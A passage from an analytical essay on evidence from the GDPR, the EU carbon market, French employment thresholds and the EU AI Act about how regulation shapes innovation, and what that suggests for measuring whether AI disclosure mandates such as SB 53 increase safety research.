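| Blind and colleagues | German firms reporting an effect on their innovation | Similar German firms reporting none | Share of sales from new products | +1.8 points incremental, −0.9 radical |
| Koski | Drug companies based in Europe, Japan and South Korea | Mostly American drug companies | Research spending | −39% by the fourth year |

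Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies measure different outcomes, such as patents, sales and budgets. A law could cut drug research without affecting software patents. The number of AI patents can also change independently of their mix.

The studies also disagree about which countries the GDPR or a similar law affected. Yoon and colleagues excluded Israel and Switzerland because they considered those countries' privacy laws as strict as the GDPR, but Israel is half of Rydfors's comparison group, and Koski used Swiss companies as controls. Koski counted Japan and South Korea as affected, while Yoon's main analysis doesn't include them. Each choice is defensible, and researchers studying AI rules will have similar arguments about which developers exceed 10^26 operations.

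Relative declines are also easy to mistake for absolute ones. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found that EU firms' data storage fell by 26% and their processing by 15% relative to similar American firms. Martin and von Grafenstein report that European demand for cloud services quadrupled between mid-2018 and mid-2022, and that the gap opened because American use grew even faster. They also doubt that the GDPR caused the gap, because the relative decline in storage was largest at manufacturers, which probably use less personal data than software companies.

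Even with excellent data, researchers can mistake the effects of other events for the effects of a law. Martin and von Grafenstein discuss a widely cited study which concluded that the GDPR drove a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Critics replied that Google was purging low-quality apps at the time and that Apple's store showed no similar loss of apps. The GDPR applied to apps in Apple's store too, so a real effect should have appeared there. Researchers studying AI mandates could similarly check whether an apparent effect appears everywhere the law applies.

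I'd put most weight on the evidence that the GDPR changed what companies worked on, and less on any single estimate of how much research it prevented.

### Patents as a measure

Most of these studies count patents because patents have dates, owners and technical descriptions, and the records go back decades. But patents are a doubtful measure even of ordinary innovation. *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?* shows that American productivity growth dropped sharply in the 1970s while patent applications stayed level, and that it fell to new lows after 2000 while applications rose to record levels. The post concludes that patents are a biased but not useless sample of innovation.

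AI patents are also hard to identify. In *AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2023) compared four methods of identifying them and found that the resulting sets overlapped by only 1.36%. Two studies of "AI patents" may therefore count mostly different inventions, which could be another reason their results differ.

The bias is probably severe for safety research. Companies patent inventions to stop competitors from using them or to charge for their use, whereas a researcher who finds a way to detect deception in a model usually wants other developers to adopt it, and so publishes a paper or a blog post. Patent counts might include some commercial safety tools, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but they would miss most interpretability research and most evaluations. Finding that a mandate had no effect on safety patents would therefore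 be very weak evidence about its effect on safety research.

Patents also take a long time to become public. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the company files it, so one filed in January 2026 would typically appear in mid-2027. Papers and model cards appear much sooner.

### Carbon prices

The most encouraging precedent comes from the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005 and requires industrial sites to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, used the market's size limits, which apply to sites rather than companies, to find comparable companies. For example, the market covers combustion plants with a capacity above 20 megawatts, so a company with one 25-megawatt plant is regulated while a company with two separate 15-megawatt plants is not. The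 compute thresholds in AI laws work in much the same way because they apply to each model separately.

This rule let Calel and Dechezleprêtre match regulated companies with unregulated ones of similar size in the same country and industry. They estimated that the carbon market raised low-carbon patenting at regulated companies by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patenting. So the market increased both the amount of low-carbon innovation and its share of the total. Supporters of AI mandates hope for the same effects on safety research.

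The effect on Europe's total low-carbon patents was much smaller, a rise of just under 1%, because regulated companies produced only a small part of them. A mandate's effect on AI safety research could be similar. Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared on at most 232 of the 2,328 conference safety papers counted earlier, or about 10%. If a mandate raised the three companies' output by 10%, the total would rise by about 1%.

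The study's main weakness is that some regulated companies had no close match, so the estimate relies on those that did. That is tolerable with thousands of companies. But in a study of SB 53, the companies without a close match would include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the estimate would leave out the main companies the study is meant to examine.

Calel and Dechezleprêtre also studied a carbon price, which rewards every further reduction in emissions. A company that invents a cleaner furnace needs fewer permits each year and can sell the technology to other companies that want to reduce the number they need. But once a developer has published an adequate safety framework, SB 53 gives it no reward for an extra interpretability paper.

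### A French size threshold

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied French employment regulations, many of which begin when a company reaches 50 employees. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, and companies of that size also respond less to growth in demand for their products. This is probably because a successful invention would make them grow and bring them under the regulations. Using a theoretical model fitted to the data, they estimated that the regulations reduce French innovation by a little over 5%. Unlike the drop below 50 employees, which is visible in the data, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

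A threshold can change the behaviour of companies still below it. Developers just under the compute threshold seemed the best comparison group for SB 53, but if they hold back research to avoid crossing it, they no longer show what bound developers would have done without the law. In the invented example, if unbound developers would each have added 6 safety papers without the law, rather than the 4 they did add, the true effect is 12 − 6 = 6 papers, not 8.

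This is probably a minor problem for safety papers, because publishing them doesn't push a developer over a compute threshold. It could matter more for research direction. A developer that cancels a large training run may also do less capabilities research, which would raise safety's share of its work. A study that used this developer as a control would then underestimate how much the law shifted the developers it covers toward safety.

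The French result also conflicts with the German one. According to Koski's summary, the French rules reduced incremental but not radical innovation, while Blind and colleagues found that the GDPR reduced radical innovation and increased incremental innovation. Both results are plausible. A French company with 49 employees may decide that a small improvement isn't worth the extra regulation but a breakthrough is. A German company that has to reorganise its customer data will find small improvements as it goes. Regulation has no general effect on innovation that a researcher could apply to AI.

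### The AI Act

Evidence on the AI Act itself is limited. Tomić and Dragičević found that EU patents in core AI technologies rose by 97.9%, compared with 78.6% in the United States. EU patents were therefore about 11% higher than if they had grown at the US rate. Yoon and colleagues reported a GDPR effect of almost exactly the same size, but with the opposite sign.

The sign of the estimate may depend on whether growth is measured in percentages or in numbers of patents. If the United States started with 400 patents for every 100 in the EU, it would have added about 314 while the EU added 98, even though the EU grew faster in percentage terms.

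Timing is a more serious problem. Tomić and Dragičević date the Act to the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and have only one year of data after it. Many of the patents from that year must have come from research that began before the proposal. The proposal also contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, so the study can't show how model developers responded to the duties in Article 55, even if we accept patents as a measure of their research.

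Their own synthetic control analysis gives no evidence of an effect on EU patenting. Its p-value was 0.583, which is what a permutation test produces when seven of twelve units, including the EU, show an effect at least as large as the EU's.

Tomić and Dragičević also found that the number of EU privacy patents fell relative to other regions while the number of high-quality ones rose, so a count of patents can mislead about quality. A mandate could similarly lead companies to publish fewer minor safety papers and more important ones.

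Their regression on policy salience (how prominent a policy is at a given time) is a more useful idea for AI researchers than the headline comparison. The usual alternative, a dummy variable that switches from 0 to 1 when a rule starts, is a poor fit for the gradual changes in patenting that they found before adoption. A salience measure can rise gradually as a bill advances and fall after a veto or a delay.

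But salience is harder to interpret causally, because politicians pay more attention to AI when it is advancing quickly, which is also when companies file more AI patents and publish more safety papers. After ChatGPT's release, attention to regulation and research on language models both rose, so regressing one on the other would show a strong relationship even if the Act had no effect. Using salience therefore requires a comparison group that experienced the same technological progress but had no reason to expect the law.

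Researchers have also looked for a change in AI medical devices around the time of the EU AI Act and found none that lasted. This is unsurprising because the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules. The finding also provides no evidence about frontier safety research, because medical device makers and developers of general-purpose models have different duties.

### How far the results carry over to disclosure duties

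The GDPR is a closer parallel to AI mandates than a carbon price, because much of it consists of duties to assess risks, keep records and report breaches. Martin and von Grafenstein argue that legal uncertainty and perceived prohibitions hold back the use of data more than cost does. Similarly, a developer that is unsure whether a release would break its published safety framework might run more tests before going ahead.

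Maximum fines differ widely between the GDPR, the AI Act and SB 53. The GDPR's maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $400 million under the GDPR, $300 million under the AI Act and $1 million per violation under SB 53. If companies responded to the GDPR because of its fines, findings about its effects would apply much better to the AI Act than to SB 53.

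Frey and Presidente found that smaller companies bore most of the GDPR's costs, and Koski found larger cuts in research at small and medium-sized companies. The state AI laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, which can hire compliance staff without taking researchers off their projects. The worst GDPR results therefore probably overstate the harm to these developers.

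Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of eleven large American financial corporations, which resemble AI developers more closely. Those with a higher share of the European market had invested more in AI five years after the GDPR took effect. The suggested reason is that the law forced them to standardise and organise their data, which they had been putting off, and AI systems need well-organised data. Requiring a developer to write down how it would recognise a dangerous model might likewise make it build tests it had been postponing. However, eleven corporations are too few to establish the GDPR's effect, and those that sell more in Europe may differ in other ways.

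The effect may also take years to become visible. In a 2019 survey by the German trade association Bitkom, 14% of companies said the GDPR had made innovation projects fail or stopped them from starting. In every Bitkom survey since 2020, the figure has been at least 56%. A study that ended after the GDPR's first year would have missed most of this change, and SB 53 has not yet been in force for a year.

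The GDPR is a poor guide to how far AI laws will spread. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* points out that the GDPR covers everyone physically in the EU, so any website that doesn't block European visitors has to comply. Companies are therefore more likely to adopt one standard worldwide under the GDPR than under AI rules.

An effect the size of the carbon market's would be too small to detect among AI developers. With the same assumptions as before (a standard deviation of 0.5 in log output), a study would need about 430 bound developers and as many unbound ones to detect a 10% rise in safety papers with 80% power, but SB 53 probably binds about five.

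Researchers are more likely to find an effect on work that a company needs for compliance. Privacy law increased patenting in compliance technologies, and one study that Martin and von Grafenstein review found this increase with no change in the total number of patents. For AI developers, the equivalent is research on evaluating dangerous capabilities, securing model weights and monitoring models used inside the company. The precedents give much less reason to expect that a disclosure duty would increase interpretability research, which no statute requires and no carbon-style price rewards.
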